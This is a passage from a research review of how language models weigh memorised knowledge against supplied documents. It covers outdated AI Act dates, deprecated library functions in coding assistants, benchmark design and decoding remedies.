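Dates solved the problem here, but the models in HoH also had dates and still lost 12 to 24 points. Murshed's sentences each state one fact, and the latest is always the right one. The dates in HoH show when a page last changed, even if the fact in question stayed the same. The two studies also used different models. A long statute with several starting dates is more like HoH, so I would not expect a date at the top of each version to work as well for the officer as it did in StaleBench.

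The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but in opposite directions for different models. Given only the current and outdated passages, Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 90.1% of the time when the current one came first and 75.1% when it came last. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 42.1% and 70.0%. Murshed saw something similar in the larger Qwen2.5 model. Sorting the top two undated results to put the newer one first raised the share of searches with a current first result from 46.4% to 92.5%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 55.8% to 32.9%. When Murshed reversed the order in which the model read the results, sorting improved the answers instead. An operator who puts the newest document first may therefore improve the search results but make the answers less accurate.

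The newest version isn't always right either. If the officer asks which dates were law on 1 July 2026, the original Article 113 is correct. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 3,050 questions about which rule applied when, using 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. The best model averaged 68.5% across the tasks.

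In the task closest to the officer's situation, a misleading introduction gave the wrong version of a rule, and the model had to answer from the right one. Accuracy reached only 26.7%. The scoring was strict, since a single wrong date could reduce an answer's score to zero. The documents also mix Bangla with English and use two calendars, so the AI Act should be easier. But the test used real amendments and fairly recent models, so the result is a reason not to assume that a model will reject an old version when given one.

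### Does memory tip the choice?

A model that has memorised the date August 2026 might favour the original Article 113 because that text agrees with its memory. Two earlier sets of tests suggest this. Xie and colleagues gave models mixed evidence, and *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes their results as showing a strong confirmation bias. Kortukov and colleagues tested models on new documents that contained old answers. Sobhani and colleagues report the same tendency with real rules, finding that models often followed a confident closed-book answer over the official text.

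Other explanations could produce the same choice:

- **Position.** Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models consistently favoured whichever evidence came earlier. The Qwen results above point the other way, so the direction seems to depend on the model or the set-up.
- **Numbers.** Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trusted the answer that more of the passages supported. A search on the AI Act could well return four old newsletters and one current page.
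- **Style.** *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) examined questions on which a retrieved passage, a passage written by a language model and the tested model's memory all gave different answers. The models still clearly preferred the machine-written passage and seldom gave the memorised answer. Agreement with memory can't explain that preference.

The effects of memory and document order may also combine. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models that had read documents on both sides needed more evidence to change their answers than models that had answered from memory alone. They were also less likely to change an answer when the document that agreed with it came first.

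A good test would first ask each model the question without documents, then supply the old and new versions together, in both orders. If memory affects the choice, models should pick the old version more often when they have memorised the old answer than when they have memorised neither, whichever version comes first. None of these studies reports that comparison for real superseded texts. I suspect memory does affect the choice for a date as widely repeated as August 2026. But changing the order of two passages changed some models' scores by 15 to 28 points, so a model may pick the old version because of where it appears rather than because it remembers it.

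## Why do coding assistants use retired functions when given the new documentation?

Software is the easiest field in which to check whether a model used the current text, because a program that calls a removed function stops with an error. Programmers get many of their functions from libraries, which are collections of ready-made code such as NumPy and SciPy, two Python libraries for scientific work. When a library's developers deprecate a function, they advise against using it and usually name a replacement. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) lists clearer code, less redundancy and bug fixes among the common reasons. A deprecated function normally keeps working until a later version removes it.

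Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave models notices of real changes. One notice reports that SciPy has removed `scipy.histogram` from its main namespace and tells programmers to use `numpy.histogram` instead. With `ages` standing for a list of numbers, the two calls are

```python
scipy.histogram(ages)   # old call, which now fails
numpy.histogram(ages)   # new call, which runs
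```

A model that has seen years of old programs may still write the first line. But one failure in the paper would not cause an error at all. GPT-4o mini received the documentation for `numpy.unique_values`, a new function that lists the distinct values in an array, and had to show how to use it. It wrote

```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

The model used the new function's name for a variable but called an older function, `unique`. The line runs because NumPy still includes `unique`. Running a program therefore catches calls to removed functions, but not calls to old ones that still work.

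### Documentation in the prompt

In *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether documentation in the prompt is enough. They had GPT-4 invent 161 updates to functions in seven Python packages, such as a `reverse` option for one of NumPy's sorting functions, and write 670 programming tasks that required these updates. A solution counted only if it passed every test with the updated function and failed at least one with the old version.

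Without the documentation, GPT-4 succeeded on 2.7% of first attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2.9%. The documentation raised these rates, but only to 34.1% and 58.7%. Three small open models reached 7 to 12% with it.

Many of the programs counted as GPT-4's failures still worked. With the documentation, 63.9% of its solutions passed the tests, including about 30% that worked without needing the update. The benchmark measures whether a model uses a new feature, but a program can often work without it.

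Ashik and colleagues tested 11 models on 270 real changes from after December 2023. All the models had earlier training cutoffs. Each model received a short notice of the change, either alone or with the full documentation. Adding the documentation raised the average share of programs that at least tried to adopt the change from 75% to 93%. Among those programs, the share that ran rose from 43% to 66%.

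The table shows where the documentation helped GPT-4o mini, the best model overall. It counts programs that both adopted the change and ran. In the last column, the model also reasoned step by step and checked its own code against the documentation.

| Kind of change | Cases | Notice only | With documentation | With documentation and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function deprecated or removed | 45 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
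| Existing function changed | 128 | 94 | 87 | 96 |
| New function added | 97 | 34 | 68 | 79 |

Full documentation helped a lot with replacements and new functions but slightly lowered the count for changed ones. Ashik and colleagues suggest that changed functions are hardest because the name stays the same while some detail differs, such as the arguments (inputs) the function accepts. Article 113 of the AI Act similarly kept its number when its dates changed.

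The models rarely used the old function outright. With the self-check, the 11 models failed to adopt the change in 195 of 2,970 programs. About 32 of these used only the old function, 24 mixed old and new, and 82 left out the requested change. Far more programs, 781, adopted the change but didn't run. Wrong arguments caused about a quarter of those failures, and nearly half were unrelated to the update.

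The counts of rare errors are uncertain because GPT-5 mini sorted the programs. It disagreed with human labels on adoption in 8.6% of a sample, which is more than the 6.6% of programs it marked as not adopting the change. The tested models are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026.

### Invented removals

The small models in *That's Deprecated!* (October 2025) kept old functions much more often. Bae and colleagues first had three Llama 3 models solve Python exercises without extra information. They picked a function or operator from each solution, then gave the model the same exercise with a statement that Python had removed that function or operator. In another version, the statement also named a replacement that worked identically and had the old name with "new_" in front.

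The table shows the percentage of answers that kept the old usage and, where the statement named a replacement, did not use it.

| Statement | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 95 | 84 | 83 |
| Function replaced by a named one | 83 | 76 | 52 |
| Operator removed | 95 | 92 | 89 |

Larger models followed the statement more often. The paper still concludes that larger models rely more on memory, which fits the answers to its questions about capital cities but not these results.

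Naming a replacement greatly reduced how often the largest model kept the old function. But the model then used both functions in another 14% of its answers. It switched fully and solved the exercise in 14% of its answers, whether or not a replacement was named.

All the statements were false, and some were very implausible, since Python is unlikely ever to remove a basic operator. They were single sentences with no supporting documentation. Ashik and colleagues' results are therefore a better guide to real updates.

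Bae and colleagues also tried to detect the conflict from the models' internal vectors. A simple classifier trained and tested on code was at least 99% accurate from layer 9 onwards in every model. But its data consisted of 234 conflicting statements and 234 true ones, so it may have learned to recognise false statements in the prompt rather than to predict whether the model would follow them. A classifier trained on factual questions was at most 80.65% accurate on code.

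Steering, which changes those vectors while the model writes, had limited success. In the largest model, it moved 11% of the remaining answers towards the statement on one set of exercises and 6% on another. It moved 26% and 20% towards memory, but a developer with new documentation would want the opposite. The 12.6% in the paper's abstract is the largest model's overall success rate on code, in both directions, with steering derived from factual questions.

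### Running the code and reading the error

A coding assistant can run its answer to see whether it fails, which a chatbot answering a legal question can't do. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of check with supplying documentation, using 328 Python problems, each written for a stated version of a library. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. The difficulty was choosing the right usage from several memorised ones, which is somewhat different from accepting a new one.

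In one problem, GPT-4o mini had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn library. It set the smoothing with `bw=1.5`, an argument deprecated in that version. The test failed with a message naming the two replacement arguments, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

The next table gives the percentage of problems solved, judged by tests withheld from the models. In the last row, a model that failed could try again after receiving the error from a separate test.

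| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and version number | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| The same, with retrieved documentation | 58.5 | 56.1 | 56.7 |
| The same as the first row, with the error after a failure | 63.4 | 65.9 | 61.3 |

The error message helped all three models more than the documentation did. One likely reason is that the message points to the exact line that needs changing, whereas with documentation the model has to find where it applies. The comparison is not quite fair, because the search found only about half of the relevant documents. Some failures in the second row may have happened because the right page was missing rather than because the model failed to use it.

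Newer models also write a lot of outdated code from memory and correct most of it after an error. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) asked models to write small programs that needed recently changed functions from libraries for the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can run, catches many mistakes before the program starts. The models could revise their code up to 15 times.

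| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Programs the compiler rejected, no feedback | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| Programs it still rejected after feedback | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Programs that passed all tests, no feedback | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Programs that passed all tests after feedback | 85.0% | 75.0% |

Checking the code while the model was writing it cut the rejections further, to 0% and 3.3%. Not every rejection involved an outdated call, and the test measured recovery from errors rather than use of documentation. But the large gains suggest that a recent assistant with a strict compiler will correct most calls to removed functions. The gap between the second and fourth rows indicates that a program that compiles can still be wrong.

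### Documentation that agents don't open

Coding agents can search for documentation and run programs, but they don't always do so when it would help. Misra and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, access to the internet and a terminal. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 48.8% of the problems, the same share the model had solved without tools. Other agents did gain from running code. One based on GPT-4o that could search the web improved from 25.4% to 50.0% when it could also run its programs.

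Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LibEvoBench* that agents keep using outdated calls because they look something up only when they notice a gap in their knowledge, and a call that still works doesn't reveal one. They did not test agents, but they found that models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better when told which version of a library to write for. Giving the models a description of the needed function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. A version number in a project file may therefore do little unless it leads the agent to open the matching documentation.

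Version 16 of the web framework Next.js replaced the file `middleware.ts` with `proxy.ts`. Next.js' *Improve agents-md prompt to force doc retrieval*, a note on a change to the project's code, reports that agents ignored a mild instruction to prefer documentation and created `middleware.ts`. The developers replaced that instruction with a blunter one that included "What you remember about Next.js is WRONG for this project."

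Vercel, the company behind Next.js, also tested how to deliver the documentation. In its *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, agents passed every test when an index of the documentation was always in their context. When the documentation came as an optional package, they passed at most 79% of the tests, even with explicit instructions to use it. Without those instructions, agents did no better with the package than with no documentation. They ignored it in more than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*.

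These are a company's tests of its own product, but they suggest that some agents write old code because they never open the documentation, rather than because their memory overrides it. If so, the remedy is to make sure they read it. Next.js now includes its documentation in the software package, with instructions for agents to read it before writing code.

Agents from other companies may skip documentation too. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that agents interacted with documentation at least once in 63% of 380 Claude Code sessions and 37% of 43 OpenAI Codex sessions. It found no cases of agents checking finished work against the documentation, perhaps because running the tests takes less effort. Without that check, outdated calls that still work would stay in the code.

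### Why code might be harder than facts

One hypothesis is that old usage is harder to displace than an old fact because the model has learned it as many separate patterns. A memorised date is a single answer, but an old function may appear in thousands of training programs, with different variable names, surrounding code and purposes. The documentation states the new rule once, and the model has to apply it everywhere one of those patterns would otherwise lead it to use the old function.

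Old usage persists in the code that models learn from. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated uses. CodeUpdateArena provides indirect evidence that examples shape coding habits more than rules do. The success rate stayed at 3 to 4% when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on an update's documentation, but rose to between 23 and 29% when they trained the models on programs that used the update.

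The length of a program could make the problem worse. Suppose a model independently chooses the new usage 99% of the time, and a program needs it in 50 places. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A model that almost always follows the documentation could therefore still leave an old call in many large programs. (Real choices are not independent, since a model tends to copy what it has already written.)

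None of these studies tests the hypothesis directly, and one result counts against a simple division between code and facts. When Bae and colleagues contradicted what Llama 3 8B had memorised, it still gave the real capital city 99% of the time and the old function 83% of the time, but the real Olympic champion only 9% of the time. How firmly the model learned something may matter more than whether it is code. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training models on different numbers and varieties of old programs, then giving them all the same documentation.

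Existing code is another possible cause. An agent working on a real project usually has files in its context that still contain the old call, and it may copy the call from them rather than recall it from training. Most of these tests used short, self-contained exercises, so they can't measure how often this happens.

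## Which test designs expose the failure, and which hide it?

The same wrong answer can come from a model's memory or from the text in its context. A coding agent may recall an outdated function call or copy it from a file, and the compliance officer's chatbot may recall August 2026 or take it from the general rule in Article 113. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they know what the model had memorised, what its context contained and which wrong answer it gave. Many published tests lack at least one of these facts, and some make the failure look rarer or more common than it is.

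### What the model already knew

The closed-book run has to come first, because a model can't fall back on a fact it never learned. Asking once is not enough, because models tend to agree with whatever answer a yes-or-no question suggests. Sun and colleagues therefore kept only answers that the model repeated when they reworded the question. This rule probably misses some facts the model knows, but the model is fairly likely to know the ones it keeps.

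The same run should also check whether the model already knows the new answer, since it could then succeed without reading anything. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on 144 questions about facts that change quickly. GPT-5.4 got 48.6% right without search and 70.1% right with it. The second score is a fair measure of the whole system, but many of the correct answers may come from memory, so it doesn't reliably show how well the model uses the pages it finds.

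A model's training cutoff can't replace this check, because changes are often reported before they take effect. Vietnam's parliament adopted the merger of provinces on 12 June 2025, and the new map took effect on 1 July. Lam and Anh point out that training data ending between those dates may include news of the merger but not the details. GPT-6 Astra's training data could have a similar gap for the AI Act.

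When Lam and Anh supplied an old and a new passage together, small models without knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14 to 30% of the time, compared with 0 to 5% for the five models with that knowledge. An average over all the models would have hidden this difference. Knowledge alone may not explain it, because the five also differed from the others in size or came from other companies.

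Some experiments in Shepard (2026), *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, screened questions even more strictly, keeping only those that the model answered correctly from a corrected text and wrongly from the old one. Scores then range from 0 for a model that ignores every correction to 1 for a model that uses them all. The screening removes questions that are too hard or that the model can guess, but the score is not comparable with ordinary accuracy.

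### Telling old answers from other errors

Test designers need to store the old answer with each question so that they can recognise it when a model gives it. They also need some questions whose answers did not change, as a baseline. In an invented example, a model gets 18% of the changed facts wrong and 10% of the unchanged ones, so only about 8 percentage points of its error rate on the changed facts are related to the change. Lam and Anh compared eleven collections of questions about changing facts, including their own, and only three clearly have both stored old answers and questions whose answers did not change.

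The control group consists of Vietnamese wards that kept both their name and their province after the reform. Some wards changed only their name, some changed only their province, and most changed both. Comparing the four groups shows whether a model has trouble with the new map or with Vietnamese addresses in general.

A question can also contain its own answer. In 779 of Lam and Anh's questions, the new ward's name already appeared in the old address, so a model could copy the right answer without knowing about the reform. They left these questions out of the controlled comparison. In Abbas and colleagues' test, however, unedited page titles still gave the old value, so a model that read it there seemed to be recalling it from memory.

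Asking for a second detail makes lucky answers less likely to pass. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that average scores on Wikipedia facts dropped by 21.7% when models also had to state correctly when the current answer became true. An officer could likewise ask which regulation set the new date. If the model names Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, it has probably used the new text, provided that the text contains that number and the law is newer than the model's training data.

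### Answer keys that expire

A test's answer key can be as outdated as the model. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked five widely used question sets against the web in July 2025. Among questions whose answers change over time, the key was out of date for 24% in Natural Questions and 64% in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. One answer in a third set's key still named China as the most populous country.

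With an outdated answer key, current answers are marked wrong and stale ones are marked right. GPT-4o mini gave an up-to-date answer that was marked wrong on 17 to 24% of these questions, depending on the question set. These estimates are rough because the automated web search retrieved the right answer in only about 90% of a sample checked by human reviewers.

Another problem with BoolQ is that the passages it supplies with its questions are also outdated. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the answer key. With them, its answers matched the key more often than current facts, by 12 percentage points, because the model was using the outdated passages.

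Hu and colleagues had the same problem with much newer questions. They checked the reference answers by hand before blaming a model for an error. In 76% of the faulty annotations they found, the correct answer had changed since the annotation was written, and in another 10% the listed page no longer supported the answer. A test of stale answers therefore needs an expiry date or someone to recheck the answer key before each run.

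### Invented changes and real ones

Researchers can test models with invented changes, which no model can have seen in training. They can make a change as large or small as they like, and change one thing at a time. But a model may be right to reject an invented change, as when a text dates the Whitehead torpedo to 1752. These tests measure how easily a text can override what a model learned in training, so a low score is not necessarily bad.

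Tests that use invented changes can also be too easy. In *Supersede* (2026), a program wrote histories in which each update took the plain form "X now Y". The strongest models answered every question correctly, apparently by looking for the last mention of X. In real conversations, where people imply or paraphrase updates, the best of three models answered 92% of 78 questions correctly. Both versions of each fact were in the conversation, so the errors came from misreading it rather than from recalling training data. But a test of context-memory conflict could look solved for the same reason if it used only plain updates.

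Shepard measured how much the wording of an update matters. Llama 3.1 8B received a saved reading of an old text about invented people and projects, along with a correction. The model used the correction in over 90% of cases when the correction named the question it answered, but in about 10% when it gave only a labelled value. When the question was named, the model adopted a false value almost as readily as a true one, so it was probably responding to the wording rather than judging which version was right.

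This is a serious problem for tests in which the new fact repeats the question's words, as Jeripity Venkata's false sentences nearly did. Article 113 doesn't repeat them, because point (c) refers to the duties by chapter and section. A test that rewrote point (c) as "The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027" would probably produce a much lower failure rate than one that used the Act's own wording.

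A real amendment avoids these problems but has others. One law may contain only a few changes, so a hundred questions about it are not a hundred independent trials. Its text differs from the old version in many ways, which makes it hard to tell what caused an error. It also becomes less useful over time, because later models will learn the new dates in training. A real amendment is therefore better for estimating how often a chatbot fails its users, while an invented one is better for finding out why.

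### Documents with fictitious twins

*MemoReason* (September 2026) combines the two. It uses the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, with 12 questions for each. It also includes ten copies of each document, with invented people, places, numbers and dates in place of the real ones. The copies had to keep events in order and numbers consistent. For example, if the original listed nine injured and five dead as fourteen casualties, the new numbers also had to add up.

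The measure compares each question only with its own twins:

Δ = average accuracy on the ten fictitious versions − accuracy on the real version

Using the same questions for real and fictitious documents is important. An earlier benchmark, CofCa, also reported that models did worse on fictitious documents, but it used different questions for each kind, so the whole gap could have come from one set of questions being harder.

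Models were less accurate on the reasoning questions when the names were fictitious, but *MemoReason* found that only 1.0 to 3.2% of their wrong answers repeated the real-world fact. A test that attributed every wrong answer to recall, on the assumption that models failed because memory no longer helped, would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

The experiment doesn't identify the reason for these mistakes. The low percentages also don't mean that models rarely override documents. A fully fictitious text is unlikely to trigger recall of the real fact, because it removes every name that might do so.

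Another experiment is closer to the officer's case. The researchers replaced only some of the names and numbers, so the documents made false statements about real people and places. Accuracy fell as the share of replacements rose towards half, then partly recovered as the documents became wholly fictitious. The amended AI Act is a similar mixture of old and new, since most of it is familiar and a few dates are new.

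How the gap is reported also affects how large it looks. Over all the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on real documents and 92.3% on fictitious ones. That is a drop of only 3.4 points, but the error rate rose by 78%, from 4.3% to 7.7%. Llama 3.1 8B had a smaller gap of 1.4 points, but mainly because it did much worse on both kinds of document.

### Rerunning a failure with only the right pages

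When a chatbot with search gives a wrong answer, the search may have missed the right page or the model may have misused it. Hu and colleagues built a procedure to tell these apart, as part of a set of tests called TREK (October 2026). For each failure, it works like this:

1. Check whether the search returned the pages needed for the answer, or others with the same information. If it didn't, check whether the model had searched for the right thing.
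2. Give the model only the right pages and ask again. If it still fails, the label is "interpretation".
3. If it succeeds, ask once more with the right pages and everything else the search had returned. If it now fails, the label is "distraction".

A failure can get one label from the first step and another from the reruns, because a model may both miss a page and be unable to use it. The labels closely matched those of two human reviewers.

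For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the reviewed failures involved a problem after retrieval, and 27.8% involved a problem with the search or its wording. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. The main cause was distraction by conflicting pages, and finding the right page was usually not the obstacle.

This result may not generalise far. The percentages are consistent with only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, and nearly half of the 144 questions came from SealQA, whose writers revised each question until leading models consistently failed it.

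Search quality still mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, 48.6% without any search, and 41.0% with Tavily, another search service, so Tavily's pages probably overturned some correct answers. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, scored 40.3% with Tavily. The two models look far apart if each uses its usual search tool and almost equal if both use Tavily, so a test that compares models should give them the same pages.

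TREK also can't measure how many of the failures came from memory. If a model reads only the right page and still repeats what it learned in training, the procedure labels the failure "interpretation", the same label it gives to a misread table. Comparing each wrong answer with the model's closed-book answer would help separate the two, and it would take little extra work because Hu and colleagues had already run every model without search.

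### When every distractor is old

In two earlier test sets, LongSeal and HoH (by Ouyang and colleagues), nearly all the misleading pages are older than the page with the right answer. A model can therefore succeed by always choosing the newest page, without working out which one answers the question. Hu and colleagues built a second set of documents to see what happens when that shortcut fails.

The researchers mixed the right pages with different kinds of distractor. One question asked about the record for Album of the Year awards. A page from before February 2024 listed two people tied at four wins. A newer page listed Taylor Swift as the record holder among artists, which is a slightly different question. They also put new dates on old pages and created fake pages with false answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

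| Pages added to the right ones | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Old pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Old pages and pages on similar questions | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| The same kinds, plus redated and forged pages | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same pages with their sources hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

The number of distractors was roughly the same in each case, so the difference came from the kind of distractor. Hu and colleagues conclude that tests with only old distractors make the task look much easier than it is. For GPT-5.4 mini, this holds even when the added distractors are genuine pages. Qwen lost only about 2 more points when genuine pages on similar questions were added to the old ones, and its large losses came from pages the researchers had redated or forged.

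The models also relied heavily on labels. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages, without changing their text, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping the web domains of correct and forged pages lowered it by 23.6 points. Some of this reliance is reasonable, since dates and sources are real evidence. But it means a test with accurate labels can't show whether a model would recognize an outdated or forged page from its text alone.

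A test on the AI Act should therefore include more than the old and new versions. It could add a 2025 newsletter that a law firm republished with an October 2026 date, and a recent page about the new prohibitions that start on 2 December 2026. A model that always picks the newest page would then give a wrong date.

### Judges with memories of their own

Researchers often have a second model grade the answers, and that model has memorised facts too. Sun and colleagues tested this on 50 free-text answers. GPT-4o received the reference answer for each and had to decide whether the answer matched it, and people graded the same answers. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

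κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two graders agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. κ was 0.90 among the human graders and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human graders.

One of the disagreements was over a question about whether someone can treat a toothache at home. The supplied passage absurdly recommended sandpaper and motor oil, but it implied the reference answer, "Yes". The tested model repeated the passage, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous and incorrect.

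This is weak evidence on its own. If chance agreement were 50%, the gap between 0.79 and 0.90 would be about three answers out of 50. In the toothache case, GPT-4o's objection may have been a response to the harm rather than to the conflict with its training data.

The larger test by Lee and colleagues, in which 13 models graded answers using altered reference answers, makes the explanation much more convincing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 points when the reference answer was replaced with a random name or term of the same type, more than with plausible replacements. But accuracy hardly changed when the replacement matched the judge model's own answer from memory, so altering the reference did not by itself cause the errors.

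GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points, even with random replacements. Rewording the instructions didn't reliably fix the problem in GPT-4o. A stricter prompt cut GPT-4o's loss on one set of questions from 37 points to 23. Asking it to reason step by step nearly removed the effect of plausible replacements on a second set but worsened the effect of random ones on a third.

A biased judge that rejects current answers makes the tested model look worse than it is. For dates and names, a simple program that looks for the old and new values avoids this. Lam and Anh scored models' answers about the reform with fixed rules like these, and the scores agreed closely with their own blind grading (κ of 0.91 and 0.89).

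### A complete test on the AI Act

The counts in this example are invented. Suppose a team writes 200 questions about provisions that the July amendment changed. It stores the old and current answers to each, checks both against the Official Journal, and makes sure no question mentions either answer.

The team first asks the questions closed-book, in several wordings. The model consistently gives the old fact for 150 of them. For 15 it already gives the new fact, and for 35 it gives some other answer or none. The team then supplies the amended Act and asks all the questions again. These are the results for the 150:

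| Answer with the amended Act supplied | Number |
|---|---|
| Current fact | 129 |
| Old fact | 12 |
| Another wrong answer | 6 |
| Both facts, or no answer | 3 |

The model overrode the document in 12 of 150 cases, or 8%. Dividing by all 200 questions would give 6%, but the model apparently had no old answer to the other 50, judging by the closed-book run. Including them would make the rate depend on how much the model had memorised.

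Dividing by all 200 questions can even reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model knew the old fact for only 60 of the questions and kept it in 6 cases. Its rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%, which is worse than the first model's 8%. Dividing by 200 would give 3%, half the first model's rate calculated the same way.

Other measures give different figures for the same run. The memorisation ratio leaves out the last two rows and comes to 12/141, or 8.5%. Counting every answer that isn't current gives 21/150, or 14%, but nearly half of those answers are not stale.

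With 150 independent questions, the 95% confidence interval around 8% runs from about 4.6% to 13.5%. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the questions will concern the same few changes. *MemoReason* handled a similar problem by resampling whole documents instead of single questions, and the team could resample whole provisions.

The team should score citations separately from answers. Suppose all 12 stale answers cite the pasted Act, and 4 of the 129 current answers cite the wrong article. A single mark for "right and properly cited" would give 125 out of 150. It would treat the four correct dates with a wrong citation the same as the stale dates, which could do an officer far more harm.

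### Which of the twelve came from memory?

The 8% still includes both recall errors and misreadings, because the old date for Annex III systems remains in Article 113 as the general date. The team can rerun the test with small changes to tell them apart.

| Further run | If the old fact persists | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, several times | The failure is stable | It was partly chance |
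| Only the amended provision | Recall, or a provision that is hard to read | Something else in the Act misled the model |
| The full Act, with a substitute for each old value still in it | Recall | Misreading, if the model gives the substitute |

The last run is the most informative. It applies value substitution to the misleading value rather than the right one. For the Annex III questions, this means changing 2 August 2026 to, say, 2 October 2026 throughout the pasted text. If the model still answers August, it must have recalled that date, because the date no longer appears in the context. If it answers October, it has wrongly taken its answer from the general rule.

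Suppose 5 of the 12 answers still give the memorised fact, 4 give the substitute and 3 are now correct. The first five errors come from recall and the next four from misreading. The last three are ambiguous, since the old date on the page may have reinforced the model's memory, or the first answer may have been a fluke. Recall then accounts for 5 to 8 of the 150 cases, or 3.3 to 5.3%. The team should rerun the other 138 questions in case the edited text produces new stale answers.

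Questions about regulated products need less of this work, because their old date is no longer in Article 113.

A second estimate comes from a fictitious twin of the Act, with the same structure but an invented name, subject and dates, so the model has no old answer to recall. If the model wrongly gives the general date in 5 of 150 cases, misreading alone produces a rate of 3.3%. Subtracting that from 8%, much as Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the citations that appeared without planted words, leaves 4.7 percentage points for memory. That may be slightly too low, because *MemoReason*'s results suggest that models misread unfamiliar documents more often than familiar ones.

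## What reduces it, and at what cost?

The compliance officer can change only the prompt. The chatbot's operator can also change how it searches, cites and checks, and the model's developer can retrain the model or change how it picks words. Most of these remedies make a model more likely to follow the text it receives, which also makes it more likely to repeat errors from an outdated or forged page.

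### Wording the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use only the document. This worked every time when Jeripity Venkata supplied single sentences, but it works less well with whole passages, and stronger wording may not fix that. When Sun and colleagues varied the strength of their instructions, the scores changed, but the same kinds of passage still caused the most trouble. The instruction also makes models follow outdated documents, so it is better suited to an officer who has the current law than to a chatbot that relies on whatever its search returns.

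Repeating the passage can help too. When Sun and colleagues repeated a contradicting passage until it was about as long as a version with an added explanation, the repetition helped at least as much as the explanation on document-only questions. The downside is unclear. According to the abstract, repetition harms tasks that need memory, but the results section describes little harm. In the errors that remained, the model tended to give whichever answer appeared most often in the context. Pasting Article 113 twice could backfire, because it would also repeat "2 August 2026". It would be safer to repeat only point (c), which sets the high-risk dates.

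*FaithfulRAG* (2025) describes an older technique that presents the document as a narrator's statement and asks for the narrator's view. The officer could do something similar by asking when the duties begin "according to the attached Act". The question is then about the text, so a model can answer it correctly even if it treats the text as fake.

Another option is to have the model quote the relevant passage before it answers. Models copy a sentence about as well when it contradicts their memory as when it agrees, and the quotation puts the new date right before the answer. The technique is promising, but the copying result is only indirect evidence that it works. It could also fail if the model quotes the general rule in Article 113 instead of the exception.

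A date helps most when it is close to the question, as in Lam and Anh's work on Vietnamese provinces. The large models in Ahmed and colleagues' study mostly needed an old rule's end date to detect that it had expired. Telling a model its training cutoff might also help, because it indicates that things may have changed since then, but no one seems to have tested this directly. The operator would have to supply the cutoff, since models often get their own wrong. A model can also treat a stated date as a trick, as Gemini 3 did with Karpathy.

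The officer could combine several of these techniques:

> Today is 20 October 2026. The attached text of the AI Act is in force and may be newer than your training data. Quote the words in Article 113 that set the starting date for systems listed in Annex III. Then answer from those words only.

The prompt leaves out the old answer, August 2026, because having it in the context makes an error more likely. Each part has some support, but the combination is untested.

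A blunt warning that the model's memory is wrong, like the one from Next.js, is reasonable for a software project that uses one known version. It would be misleading for the AI Act, because the July amendment left much of the law unchanged.

### Subtracting the remembered answer

A developer can also act on the scores from which the model chooses each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which scores every possible next word twice, once with the document in the context and once without it. It then combines the two scores:

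adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the document − a × score without it

The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The correction raises the probability of words that the document makes more likely and lowers the probability of words that the model would have written anyway. In the paper's example, LLaMA's input states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that Argentina has won two.

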